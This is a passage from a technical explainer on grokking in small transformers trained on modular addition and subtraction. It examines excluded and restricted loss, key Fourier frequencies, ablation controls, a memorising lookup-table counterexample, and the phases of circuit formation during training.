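To find out what was missing, Furuta and colleagues split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residual left after subtracting the waves at all frequencies. A complete two-dimensional Fourier transform would leave no residual, so they must have used a narrower set of waves. The residual probably includes products that mix two different frequencies.

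| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| Residual | 5.39 | 21.8 |

In the addition networks, the non-key frequencies contribute practically nothing. On their own, they give chance-level loss, and adding them to the key frequencies leaves the loss unchanged. All the harmful noise is in the residual, which doubles the loss when added back.

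In the subtraction networks, the residual is essential. Adding it to the key frequencies reduces the loss from 0.71 to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, while adding the other frequencies reduces it only to 0.56. The residual alone has a loss of 21.8, much worse than a blind guess, so it seems to correct the key frequencies rather than find the answer on its own.

The other frequencies also matter, but less. Removing them while keeping everything else raises the loss 40-fold, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Furuta and colleagues call a non-key frequency "dependent" if removing it raises the loss. They found several in subtraction and none in addition. Their threshold was an increase of only 10⁻⁹, less than 1% of the subtraction networks' loss, so the label alone doesn't mean a frequency is important.

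The mathematics of subtraction doesn't explain the failure. Subtracting b is the same as adding 113 − b (or 97 − b in these networks), which means turning the other way on the circle. The Fourier multiplication algorithm therefore works equally well for subtraction after a few sign changes. Networks that Furuta and colleagues trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together showed the same pattern of frequencies in the logits for addition and subtraction. The networks trained on subtraction alone had embeddings about as sparse as those for addition but reached a less tidy solution, so sparse frequencies in the embedding don't guarantee a low restricted loss.

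It is unclear how general the failure is. Furuta and colleagues report averages over three seeds, so a loss of 0.71 could mean that all three networks failed moderately or that one failed badly. Their input format was also unusual. The networks had no positional embeddings (weights that mark each symbol's place in the sequence), and they produced the answer at the position of b, with no equals sign after b. The two numbers therefore reached the output by different routes. The addition networks used the same format and passed, so the format alone can't explain the failure, but it may matter more when the answer depends on the order of the numbers.

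In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained subtraction networks in a format closer to the mainline model's, with an equals sign at the end and learned positional embeddings that distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). Computing the restricted loss of such networks for several seeds would help separate the effect of subtraction from the effect of the input format.

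## Removing only the key frequencies: the test of necessity

To check whether a network has a second way to reach its answers, Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies and kept everything else. In the mainline model, they deleted the part of the neuron activations that lies along the ten read-out directions. The loss rose from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. In the other four initialisations, they removed the key frequencies from the logits, and the loss rose even further.

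| Key frequencies | Removed from | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 (mainline) | Neuron activations | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.27 |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | Logits | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 |
| 40, 44, 53 | Logits | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
| 31, 45, 49, 52 | Logits | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 |
| 17, 32, 42, 51 | Logits | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 |

Deleting the read-out directions is the less specific of the two methods. The neurons affect the logits almost entirely through these ten directions, so deleting those directions would also destroy a memorised table that used them. Removing waves from the logits removes only the patterns in a and b at the key frequencies, and would leave most of such a table intact. The results from the other four networks are therefore better evidence for the key-frequency hypothesis than the mainline model's loss of 5.27.

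The difference in method probably also explains why 5.27 is the lowest of the five losses. In the mainline model, waves in a + b account for 93% to 98% of the variation along each read-out direction. Removing the whole direction also removes the rest, but removing only the waves leaves it in the logits.

This remainder may also explain the loss of 11. The network with that loss has only three key frequencies, and its waves are much taller, reaching a height of 327 along the read-out directions, compared with at most 156 in the other networks. A remainder of a few percent is therefore a larger disturbance in this network. The unexplained variance, summed over all the read-out directions, is about 2,900 for this network and 590 to 720 for the other three networks whose logits had waves removed. The mainline model's total is about 520, so its logits are probably not much cleaner than those of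 the other three.

### Why the result is worse than chance

A network can do worse than a blind guess because the leftover scores are still higher for some answers than for others, regardless of which answer is right.

Suppose the scores carry no information about the right answer. Then, whatever the scores are, each of the 113 answers is equally likely to be the right one, and the expected loss is the average of −ln p(c) over all of them. Because −ln is a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The 113 probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/113:

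average of −ln p(c) ≥ −ln(1/113) = ln 113 ≈ 4.73

The two sides are equal only if every answer has the same probability. Any uninformative preference raises the expected loss, because being confidently wrong raises the loss more than being confidently right lowers it. With two possible answers, for example, giving each 50% produces a loss of 0.69. An arbitrary guess that gives one answer 90% and the other 10% has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, for an average of 1.20.

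If the leftover logits were independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation s, the expected loss would be about ln 113 + s²/2. The mainline model's loss of 5.27 would then correspond to s ≈ 1. The formula becomes inaccurate for larger s, but losses of 6.5 to 6.8 correspond to an s of roughly 2, and a loss of 11 to roughly 4. These values are modest compared with the standard deviation of the mainline model's intact logits, which is about 12.

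Nanda and colleagues also report a much more extreme case, in which they set the output of all the attention heads to zero. No information about a or b could then reach the position of the equals sign, so the network gave every pair the same 113 scores. Its loss was 24.3 because those scores were much higher for some answers than for others.

A loss above ln 113 (about 4.73), however, doesn't prove that the leftover logits are uninformative. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 99% on half the pairs and one in a million on the other half has a loss of 6.9, even though it gets about half the pairs right. Measuring accuracy would show that such logits are informative. Multiplying them all by a small positive number could also show this, because if the right answer's logit is higher than the others on average, a small enough multiplier brings the loss below ln 113.

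### Removing one frequency at a time

Nanda and colleagues concluded that all five key frequencies are necessary components of the network because removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss. But whether a single frequency is necessary depends on how low the loss has to be. Of the removals Balcells tested, removing the frequency-52 neurons raised the loss the most, by a factor of about 120,000, to 0.024. At that loss, the network still typically gives the right answer a probability of 97.6%.

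The remaining four waves explain why the damage is so limited. Each of them still peaks at the right answer, so removing the fifth reduces the right answer's lead without putting another answer ahead. The size of the reduction follows from the heights of the waves, which Nanda and colleagues list for each read-out direction. Converted to logits, they are about 5.9, 5.6, 5.9, 8.9 and 8.5 for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (The conversion assumes that the cosine and sine lists for the answers have length 1, the convention that Fuentes and colleagues use.)

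With all five waves at these heights, the right answer leads the strongest wrong one by 17.6. The table gives the lead when each frequency is removed in turn, the loss the other four waves would produce on their own, and the loss Balcells measured.

| Frequency removed | Strongest wrong answer | Lead of the right answer | Calculated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 away | 10.9 | 0.00008 | 0.00020 |
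| 35 | 24 away | 9.0 | 0.00027 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | 48 away | 7.6 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 39 away | 6.6 | 0.0027 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 16 away | 4.7 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The calculation puts the frequencies in the right order and comes within a factor of 2.5 of every measured loss. Its results are always too low, perhaps because it leaves out the noise in the logits. The match is also inexact because Balcells removed groups of neurons, so the 79 unassigned neurons could still supply a little of the missing frequency.

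Frequency 52 matters most because it is the only one that strongly lowers the logit of the answer 16 away from the correct one. Frequency 42 has a slightly larger amplitude, but removing it hurts the network's performance less.

Removing several frequencies together raises the loss far more than removing them one at a time. By the same calculation, removing both 41 and 52 would raise the loss to about 0.7. The five measured losses in the table add up to only 0.032, whereas deleting all ten read-out directions gives a loss of 5.27. So the mainline model needs the set of key frequencies to answer at all, but may need any single one only to reach a very low loss.

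### Comparison with randomly chosen frequencies

Almost any large deletion can harm a network, so the test of necessity also needs a control that removes randomly chosen frequencies. If that does as much damage, the network doesn't depend on the key frequencies more than on others.

The outcome of this control is nearly certain in advance for the mainline model's logits. The key frequencies hold almost all of the variation, and deleting everything else reduced the loss. Five randomly chosen frequencies would usually include few or none of the key ones, so removing them would change little. The control would remove the same number of frequencies as the original test, but usually much less of the variation.

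The necessity test could have failed even though the key frequencies dominate the logits. A second mechanism that added 10 to the right answer's logit would account for less than 1% of the variation in the logits, but on its own, without noise, it would give a loss of about 0.005.

Random frequencies are a more informative control when a network favors its leading frequencies less strongly. Sager and colleagues tried both removing and keeping frequencies in their networks for addition modulo 31, which has only 15 frequencies. The networks had no attention and two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and they trained on 60% of the 961 pairs. For each number k, Sager and colleagues compared the k strongest frequencies in the first layer's weights with k random ones, always keeping the constant and treating both inputs alike.

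Sager and colleagues did this with five random seeds and two ways of training. They trained the standard networks using ordinary backpropagation with the Adam optimiser. For the equalised networks, they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. The table shows average test accuracy, where chance is about 3%.

| Network and frequencies | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
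|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, strongest removed | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Standard, random removed | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| Standard, strongest kept | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, random kept | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
| Equalised, strongest removed | 91% | 73% | 46% | 23% | 10% | 3% |
| Equalised, random removed | 94% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 32% | 16% |
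| Equalised, strongest kept | 14% | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 96% |
| Equalised, random kept | 10% | 23% | 43% | 64% | 80% | 92% |

Removing the strongest frequencies did more damage than removing random ones in every seed, for every k from 2 to 14. At k = 6, the standard networks fell to 19% accuracy without their six strongest frequencies and to 62% without six random ones. Part of the damage in the random control comes from removing strong frequencies by chance, since a random draw of six out of 15 includes an average of 2.4 of the strongest six.

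The control also shows that necessity can be a matter of degree. Accuracy falls steadily as more of the strongest frequencies are removed, with no sharp boundary between key frequencies and the rest. The boundary is even less clear in the equalised networks, which still reach 46% accuracy without their six strongest frequencies. Both kinds of network are also further from the ideal algorithm than the mainline model, as the cosine formula explains 57% of the variation in the standard networks' logits and 42% in the equalised ones, compared with 95% in the mainline model.

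Fuentes and colleagues compared the mainline model's five key frequencies with 20 random control planes in the embedding space, scaled to the same norm. They measured how much the network's internal map distorted small circles in each plane. The random planes usually had more distortion, but three of the 20 fell within the range of the key frequencies. The experiment didn't measure loss, so it doesn't test necessity, but the overlap is a good reason to use many random draws.

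### Removing frequencies from the inputs or the logits

Sager and colleagues removed frequencies from the inputs, whereas excluded loss removes them from the logits. The wave is subtracted at the end, so every earlier step runs as usual, and the other waves in the output don't change.

Removing a wave from the inputs prevents the hidden neurons from multiplying it or combining it with other waves. It can also switch neurons on or off, because they output zero whenever their input is negative, and this can alter waves at other frequencies in the output. Some of the damage may come from giving later layers inputs unlike any in training.

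The two methods can therefore give different results for the same network. The Pizza algorithm takes in waves at frequency k, but part of its output is at frequency 2k. Removing frequency k from the logits would leave the 2k part, while removing frequency k from the inputs would eliminate it. An input filter could also damage memorised answers, because a network that has memorised its training pairs still has to distinguish the input numbers. If an input filter does a lot of damage, the network depends on those waves somewhere, but it may not use them to add.

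### Why excluded loss uses training pairs

When a finished network answers nearly every pair correctly, the damage from removing the key frequencies can show up on both training pairs and unseen pairs. The choice of pairs matters much more when tracking excluded loss during training, as Nanda and colleagues did on the training pairs.

Excluded loss on unseen pairs would be high at the start of training, when the network cannot answer them at all, and at the end, when it cannot answer them without the key frequencies. A high value would therefore not distinguish a network that has yet to learn addition from one that relies entirely on the trigonometric circuit.

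On training pairs, the network answers correctly from about epoch 1,400, first from memory and later by calculation. Suppose 70 + 50 is one of those pairs. If the network has memorised 7 as the answer, removing the few key frequencies should leave the memory largely intact, provided memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. If the network computes 7 from the key frequencies, removing them prevents it from producing that answer. The gap between the excluded loss and the ordinary training loss therefore indicates how much the network relies on the key frequencies for training pairs.

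A small gap between excluded loss and ordinary loss doesn't mean that the circuit is absent, because the model may still get the answers from a memorised table when the key frequencies are removed. Excluded loss rises only once memorisation alone can no longer keep it low.

The calculation still requires the logits for all 12,769 pairs, because the waves are orthogonal over the full table but not over an arbitrary 30% of it. The course code that Balcells reproduces finds the key-frequency waves in the full table, subtracts them, and then averages the loss over only the training pairs, although Balcells's text describes this as a loss over the entire dataset. The code removes each key frequency separately, producing five curves, whereas Nanda and colleagues remove all the key frequencies together for their main curve.

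## What a network that only memorised would score

Excluded loss rests on the assumption by Nanda and colleagues that a memorising solution "should be spread out in the Fourier domain". The extreme case is a lookup table that stores only its training pairs, which is simple enough to check by hand. The figures below for this case are calculated, not taken from a published experiment.

The table gives the right answer a logit M on the 30% of pairs in the training set. Every other logit is zero, including all 113 logits on each unseen pair. Its training loss is

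ln(1 + 112·exp(−M))

which comes to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for M = 18.5. On unseen pairs the table can only guess, so its loss there is 4.73. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every sum is equally common in the training set, so that about 34 of the 113 pairs that add up to 7 are in it, and likewise for every other answer.

### The table's share of the key frequencies

The table's logits for the answer 7 are 18.5 on 34 pairs and zero on the other 12,735. All 34 pairs add up to 7 because the memorised answers are correct.

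Keeping only functions of a + b replaces each logit with its average over the 113 pairs that have the same sum. For pairs that add up to 7, the average is 0.3 × 18.5 = 5.55, and for all other pairs it is zero. This leaves a spike at a single sum, which contains every frequency in equal amounts. A constant and two waves for each of the 56 frequencies make up the 113 independent functions of a + b. The ten sum directions at the five key frequencies therefore hold 10/113 of the spike, and the part they hold peaks at 5.55 × 10/113 = 0.49.

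Written out for any pair and any answer c, with f for the fraction of pairs in the training set, the part of the logit in the ten sum directions is

(2fM/113) · Σ cos(w_k(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's formula, with waves 0.098 high. The waves in the finished mainline model are about 60 to 90 times higher.

The averaging step keeps a fraction f of the variation in the logits, and the ten directions hold 10/113 of what remains. With f = 0.3, they hold 10 × 0.3/113, or about 2.7%, of the original variation.

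The assumption that memorisation is spread out is therefore correct across frequencies, since each of the 56 has the same share. It is less accurate across the 12,769 components of the two-dimensional transform. Ten components chosen at random would hold only 0.08% of the variation on average. The sum directions hold 34 times that, because correct answers depend on a + b even when a table stores them one by one. In a table of random answers, the sum directions would hold only an even share on average.

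### Excluded loss stays low

Removing the ten sum directions lowers the right answer's logit on a training pair from 18.5 to 18.01. The wrong answers' logits rise or fall by less than 0.4. The excluded loss is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a loss of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ before the removal. The table still answers every training pair correctly with near certainty, as Nanda and colleagues' reasoning requires.

The calculation also helps in judging the size of a rise in excluded loss. When the loss is small, taking one unit off the right answer's lead multiplies the loss by e, or about 2.7. For their removal to raise the table's loss to 0.01, the key frequencies would have to supply about 9.2 of the 18.5 units in its lead, almost 20 times what they do supply. A modest rise on a logarithmic plot is therefore compatible with pure memorisation, but a rise to 0.01 or higher would require the key frequencies to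 supply at least about half of the lead.

### Restricted loss and restricted accuracy disagree

A network that has learned only its training pairs should have a restricted loss close to chance. For the lookup table it is 4.25, slightly better than the chance loss of 4.73. The right answer gets a probability of 1.43%, compared with 0.88% for a uniform guess.

Restricted accuracy, by contrast, is 100%. With the mainline model's five frequencies, the right answer has a restricted logit of 0.49. The sum of the five cosines is lower for all 112 wrong answers, and the highest logit among them is 0.25, at a distance of 16 from the right answer. The right answer therefore ranks first for every pair, including the 70% that the table never stored.

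The filter supplies the answers for the unseen pairs. The Fourier transform runs over all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, so the filter averages memorised answers into the logits of unseen pairs with the same sum. If 70 + 50 is not in the training set but 60 + 60 is, the memorised answer to 60 + 60 helps produce a 7 for 70 + 50. The network itself can't use this average when it receives 70 and 50.

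A random training set makes the result slightly imperfect, because some sums are more common in it than others. The number of training pairs per sum typically varies by about 5 around the average of 34. If the training set held only 20 pairs that add up to 7 but 40 that add up to 23, the filter would rank 23 above 7 on every pair whose answer is 7. With a random 30% of pairs, this should happen for one or two of the 113 sums, leaving an accuracy of about 99%.

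Noise is a more serious complication. A real network that has memorised its training pairs produces unequal logits on unseen pairs, and often gives a wrong answer a much higher logit than the others. The next table shows the effect of adding independent Gaussian noise to the lookup table's logits on unseen pairs. The accuracies are rough estimates for a random training set.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Loss on unseen pairs, unfiltered | Restricted accuracy, all pairs | Restricted loss, all pairs |
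|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 99% | 4.25 |
| 4 | 11 | 75% | 4.25 |
| 12 | 31 | 15% | 4.29 |

Accuracy stays far above the chance level of 0.9% even when the noise is as large as the spread of the finished mainline model's logits, because ten directions out of 12,769 contain very little of the independent noise. But noise in a real network is unlikely to be independent from pair to pair, and patterns shared by many pairs would not average out in the same way.

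Restricted loss is a much stricter test than accuracy because it depends on the size of the waves as well as on which answer they favour. Multiplying all the logits by 0.01 leaves accuracy unchanged but moves the loss towards its chance level. M would have to be about 1,400 for the table's five waves to be as high as those that give a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues track accuracy during training with only the key frequencies kept. They conclude that, noise aside, the model learns to generalise before it removes the noise. A low restricted loss can support that conclusion, but high restricted accuracy alone can't, because a lookup table would also score highly.

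The accuracy test by Sager and colleagues avoids this problem because they filtered the inputs. The network still had to compute each pair's answer from that pair's own numbers, and logits from training pairs could not affect the result. A test on the logits could avoid the problem by fitting the waves to the unseen pairs alone. The lookup table's logits are all zero for those pairs, so its restricted loss would return to 4.73.

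The protection that restricted loss offers also depends on a short list of frequencies. For the same lookup table:

- Five frequencies give a restricted loss of 4.25.
- Nine frequencies, as in one of the networks trained with dropout, give about 3.9.
- All 56 frequencies give 0.36, because the filter then keeps the whole spike of 5.55.

The network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 uses every available frequency. A low restricted loss would be weak evidence that such a network generalises, because a lookup table for the same task, holding 30% of the pairs and with the same M, would score 0.08.

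### Why the training pairs score no better than the rest

The sum directions give identical logits to all pairs with the same sum, so restricted loss is nearly the same on training pairs as on all pairs. For the lookup table with a random training set, the difference would be about 0.01.

The table is therefore a counterexample to Balcells's inference that if the losses are equal, the sum directions serve only the general solution. The table has no general solution, and everything in its sum directions comes from memorised answers.

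The 20- and 40-component versions can in principle distinguish training pairs from unseen ones, because they also keep waves that depend on a and b in other ways. On average, each component the filter keeps returns 1/12,769 of a pair's own logit to that pair. The ten difference directions in the 20-component version give the right answer an advantage of 18.5 × 10/12,769 = 0.014 on training pairs. The 40-component version adds 20 linear terms, which raises the advantage to 0.043.

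| Components kept or removed | Share of the variation | Excluded loss | Restricted loss, training pairs | Restricted loss, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 2.8% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.24 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 2.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.22 | 4.26 |

The choice of version hardly matters for a lookup table. Even with 40 components, the gap between training and unseen pairs would be 0.04, which is almost invisible on a plot that runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10.

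### How real networks memorise

A lookup table has no structure beyond its answers, but a trained network that only memorises might use some frequencies more than others to store its answers. Published measurements of this are mixed, and most are of weights, not logits.

The best support for diffuse memorisation comes from Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*. They trained two-layer networks without attention on modular addition after replacing some training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising. For each hidden neuron, they took the Fourier transform of its weights and computed the inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/p, where p is the modulus, if all are equally large.

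With 35% of the training labels randomised and no regularisation, the neurons fell into a low-ratio group and a high-ratio group. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the lowest ratios, the network lost its memorised wrong answers but still did well on unseen pairs. Starting with the highest ratios had the opposite effect. So the neurons that memorised were the ones whose weights were spread over many frequencies. But random labels are an easy case for the assumption, because they have no connection to a + b. Networks that memorise correct labels, which do depend on a + b, look less diffuse.

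In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 and saved each one when it first reached 99% training accuracy. At that point, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.00%. Swaroop then replaced every neuron's weights with ideal waves, using only the neuron's strongest frequency and the phases (the positions of the peaks) found in its weights. The rebuilt networks got 81% of unseen pairs right with cosine waves and 85% with square waves on the inputs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, the chance level.

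So the memorising weights already contained much of the right arrangement of waves. Like restricted accuracy, though, the 81% and 85% don't reflect how large those waves were in the original network, because Swaroop set all their heights to 1. Accuracy was significantly lower when Swaroop used the heights and biases found in the weights instead. In networks trained with 30% of their labels randomised, the gap between real and rebuilt networks lasted to the end of training, when the real networks had 0.4% accuracy and the rebuilt ones had 96%.

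Random guessing would get about 68 of the 6,586 unseen pairs right, so the score of 0.00% also implies that the networks must have been avoiding the right answers. This is likely because, for a given a, only one value of b produces each answer. In addition modulo 113, for example, if 70 + 50 is not in the training set, no training example with a = 70 has the answer 7, and the network may learn not to give 7 when a is 70. This would weaken the averaging effect in restricted accuracy. In the lookup table for addition modulo 113, lowering the right answer's logit by 7.9 on unseen pairs would cancel the effect completely.

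He et al. also describe memorisation as partly periodic. In their account, frequencies compete within each neuron from the start, and the network first fits its training pairs with a "perturbed" version of the Fourier solution. Weight decay later removes the noise in the other frequencies.

A transformer with the same dimensions as the mainline model gives a more direct comparison. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the strength of each frequency before and after the network grokked addition modulo 113. At the earlier checkpoint, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 13%. The three frequencies that dominated the network after grokking already held 28% of the squared size of both its embedding and its unembedding (the final weights, which produce the logits). An even spread across all frequencies would have given them 5%. After grokking, they held 89%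 of the embedding and over 99% of the unembedding.

That network was no longer only memorising at the earlier checkpoint, since its 13% accuracy was about 15 times chance. Its logits are also evidence of this. The analysis averaged them over all pairs, grouped by each candidate's distance from the right answer. A lookup table would produce a single spike at distance zero, with all wrong answers level. The transformer's average also peaked at zero, but strong waves at its leading frequencies produced the next highest peaks at distances of 7 and 14. According to the published figures, the largest of these waves was about 56 high, compared with 0.1 for the lookup table.

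Nanda and colleagues ran the closest published test of excluded loss on a network that only memorised. They trained a network without weight decay, and it never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise.

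## How the two losses move during training, and when the circuit formed

Nanda and colleagues also used the two losses to work out when the mainline model learned to add. They saved copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. They used the five key frequencies from the finished network to compute both losses at each checkpoint, and plotted these losses next to the ordinary training and test loss.

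Nanda and colleagues call the two losses progress measures, a term from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022). A hidden progress measure changes before a sudden jump in performance, is causally linked to the jump and varies more smoothly than performance does. Barak and colleagues derived theirs from a theory of what training should amplify, whereas Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from a trained network. The causal link is the hardest part of the definition to establish. Removing waves from a checkpoint's logits shows what that checkpoint's answers depend on, but the connection to a jump thousands of epochs later is an inference.

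Excluded loss first appeared in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted in August 2022. In that version of the loss, they removed one frequency at a time. The post also has an early form of restricted loss, called trig loss.

### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the mainline run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Curve | Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400 | Circuit formation, 1,400 to 9,400 | Cleanup, 9,400 to 14,000 |
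|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |
| Sparsity of the frequencies | Nearly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

During memorisation, the network barely uses the five frequencies, so excluded loss falls along with training loss and restricted loss stays high.

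The ordinary loss curves barely move during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. Excluded loss rises, which means the network's answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network moves smoothly from memorising answers to computing them, and that the circuit is in place "well before" grokking.

Test loss drops only during cleanup. According to Nanda and colleagues, the memorised answers by then add more to the weight penalty than they take off the training loss, so weight decay removes them. In this account, the network has already learned to add before test accuracy jumps, and accuracy jumps because the memorised answers no longer interfere.

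The curves are evidence against one early explanation of grokking. Millidge (2022) suggested that a network might wander at random among the solutions that fit its training data until it reaches one that generalises. If so, we would not expect excluded loss to rise steadily for thousands of epochs before the network generalises.

### A worked example of the changeover

A simple calculation shows how a gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. Its setup comes from a simulation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) that combined two lookup tables. Both tables give the right answer on training pairs. On unseen pairs, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

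Suppose the two tables' contributions to the right answer's logit always add up to 18.5 on a training pair. Training loss then stays at 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, whatever each table's share. Suppose also that the generalising table gradually takes over from the other, and that the ablations separate the two tables perfectly.

| Share supplied by the generalising table | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
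|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.73 | 18.5 | 0% |
| A quarter | 0.00011 | 0.74 | 9.3 | 0% |
| Half | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.70 | Tie |
| Three quarters | 0.74 | 0.00011 | 0.00020 | 100% |
| All | 4.73 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

Test accuracy switches from 0% to 100% at the halfway point, where the right answer from the generalising table overtakes the wrong answer from the other table. Excluded loss has already risen a hundredfold by the time the generalising table supplies a quarter of the total. On a logarithmic plot, the rise in excluded loss is therefore visible before the switch, even though nothing special happens in the network at any point.

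The example also shows why it is hard to say when the circuit formed. A reader could date it to the first clear rise in excluded loss, at a share of a quarter or less, or to the point where excluded loss approaches its final level, at a share of three quarters or more, after the jump in test accuracy.

In the real run, test loss stayed flat during circuit formation, whereas in the example it falls from the start.

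### Weights, sparsity and the height of the waves

Nanda and colleagues tracked three other quantities that do not depend on removing anything from the logits. One is the sum of squared weights, which weight decay acts on directly. This sum rises during memorisation and then falls, first smoothly and then sharply. Because the fall coincides with circuit formation, they think weight decay probably drives both circuit formation and cleanup.

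Nanda and Lieberum also noticed that between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, the weights of the hidden layer shrink until their total size matches that of the other weight matrices. When a network multiplies two matrices, doubling one and halving the other leaves the result unchanged, but the sum of their squared entries is smallest when the two are equally large. The hidden layer had grown out of proportion during memorisation, which suggests that it held most of the memorised answers.

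*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a general reason for this order of events. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training with a small weight decay λ first fits the data quickly and then slowly shrinks the weights. This slow phase starts at a time of order 1/λ, which would be roughly 1,000 epochs for the mainline model's settings, close to the observed end of memorisation. The match is only suggestive, because the proof covers an idealised form of gradient descent rather than AdamW. The proof also describes a single slow phase, without separate stages for building the circuit and cleaning up.

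With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each update shrinks every weight by 0.1%. At that rate, a weight that no longer helps to reduce the loss falls to 1% of its size in about 4,600 epochs, which is the length of the cleanup phase. The timing fits a memorised solution that stopped being useful around epoch 9,400 and then decayed.

By the same calculation, weights that stopped being useful at epoch 1,400 would have shrunk to 0.03% of their size by epoch 9,400. The memorised solution must therefore have kept reducing the training loss for much of circuit formation. The estimate is rough because logits depend on products of weights and can fade faster than any single weight.

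Nanda and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the embedding and in W_L. It rises most sharply during cleanup, after most of the rise in excluded loss. But some frequencies already stand out in the 2022 post's plot of the embedding at epoch 7,000, about 2,000 epochs before grokking starts.

They also fitted the five waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to the logits at each checkpoint and plotted the coefficients, which all grow smoothly. A coefficient is easier to interpret than a loss because it is the height of a wave. The heights end between about 5.6 and 8.9, while the lookup table from the previous section would give about 0.1. But the coefficients do not measure the rest of the logits, so they cannot show when the circuit becomes strong enough to overcome the memorised solution.

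### Checks on other networks

The four other initialisations of the mainline network went through the same phases. In each run, restricted loss fell before test loss, and sparsity rose slowly and then quickly. Nanda and colleagues did not plot excluded loss for these four runs, only restricted loss and sparsity, so fewer runs support the long rise in excluded loss than the early fall in restricted loss.

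They plotted excluded loss for a two-layer transformer, where it also changed fairly smoothly before grokking. This is a useful check because the extra layer gives the network more ways to compute the answer. They showed only one of five runs to keep the plot readable. Training was less stable, with sudden spikes in loss known as slingshots, and the five runs ended with test losses from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.065.

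The run without weight decay serves as a control. Excluded loss never rose in that run, so long training alone is not enough to raise it. But a network that never forms the circuit has no obvious key frequencies to remove, so the result would be more convincing if it held for each of the 56 frequencies.

The circuit can also form without weight decay. Dropout of 20% or 50% led to grokking in all three runs at each setting, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

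The phases also depend on the size of the task. For addition modulo 53, networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but grokked with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the smaller task has fewer answers to memorise, so weight decay penalises memorisation less and must be stronger to favour the general solution. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised immediately at every weight decay tried, so there was no delay to divide into phases.

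### Two sets of dates for one run

Nanda and Lieberum's post divides the mainline run differently from the paper.

| Stage in the 2022 post | Epochs |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,000 |
| Interpolation between memorising and generalising | 1,000 to 9,000 |
| Generalisation | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Cleaning up noise | 9,000 to 13,000 |
| Stability | From 13,000 |

Trig loss falls steeply during the extra stage, from epochs 8,000 to 12,000. Nanda and Lieberum took this as a sign that the generalising circuit "rapidly develops" then. Test loss followed with only a slight delay, which they explained by saying that good test performance needs both a strong generalising circuit and the removal of the memorised one.

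In the paper's account, the circuit is complete by epoch 9,400 and the rest of training is cleanup. But restricted loss, the successor to trig loss, keeps falling throughout cleanup and bends around the point where grokking begins. If we use restricted loss to date the circuit's formation, much of its growth coincides with the jump in test accuracy. The claim that the circuit formed well before the jump relies mainly on excluded loss.

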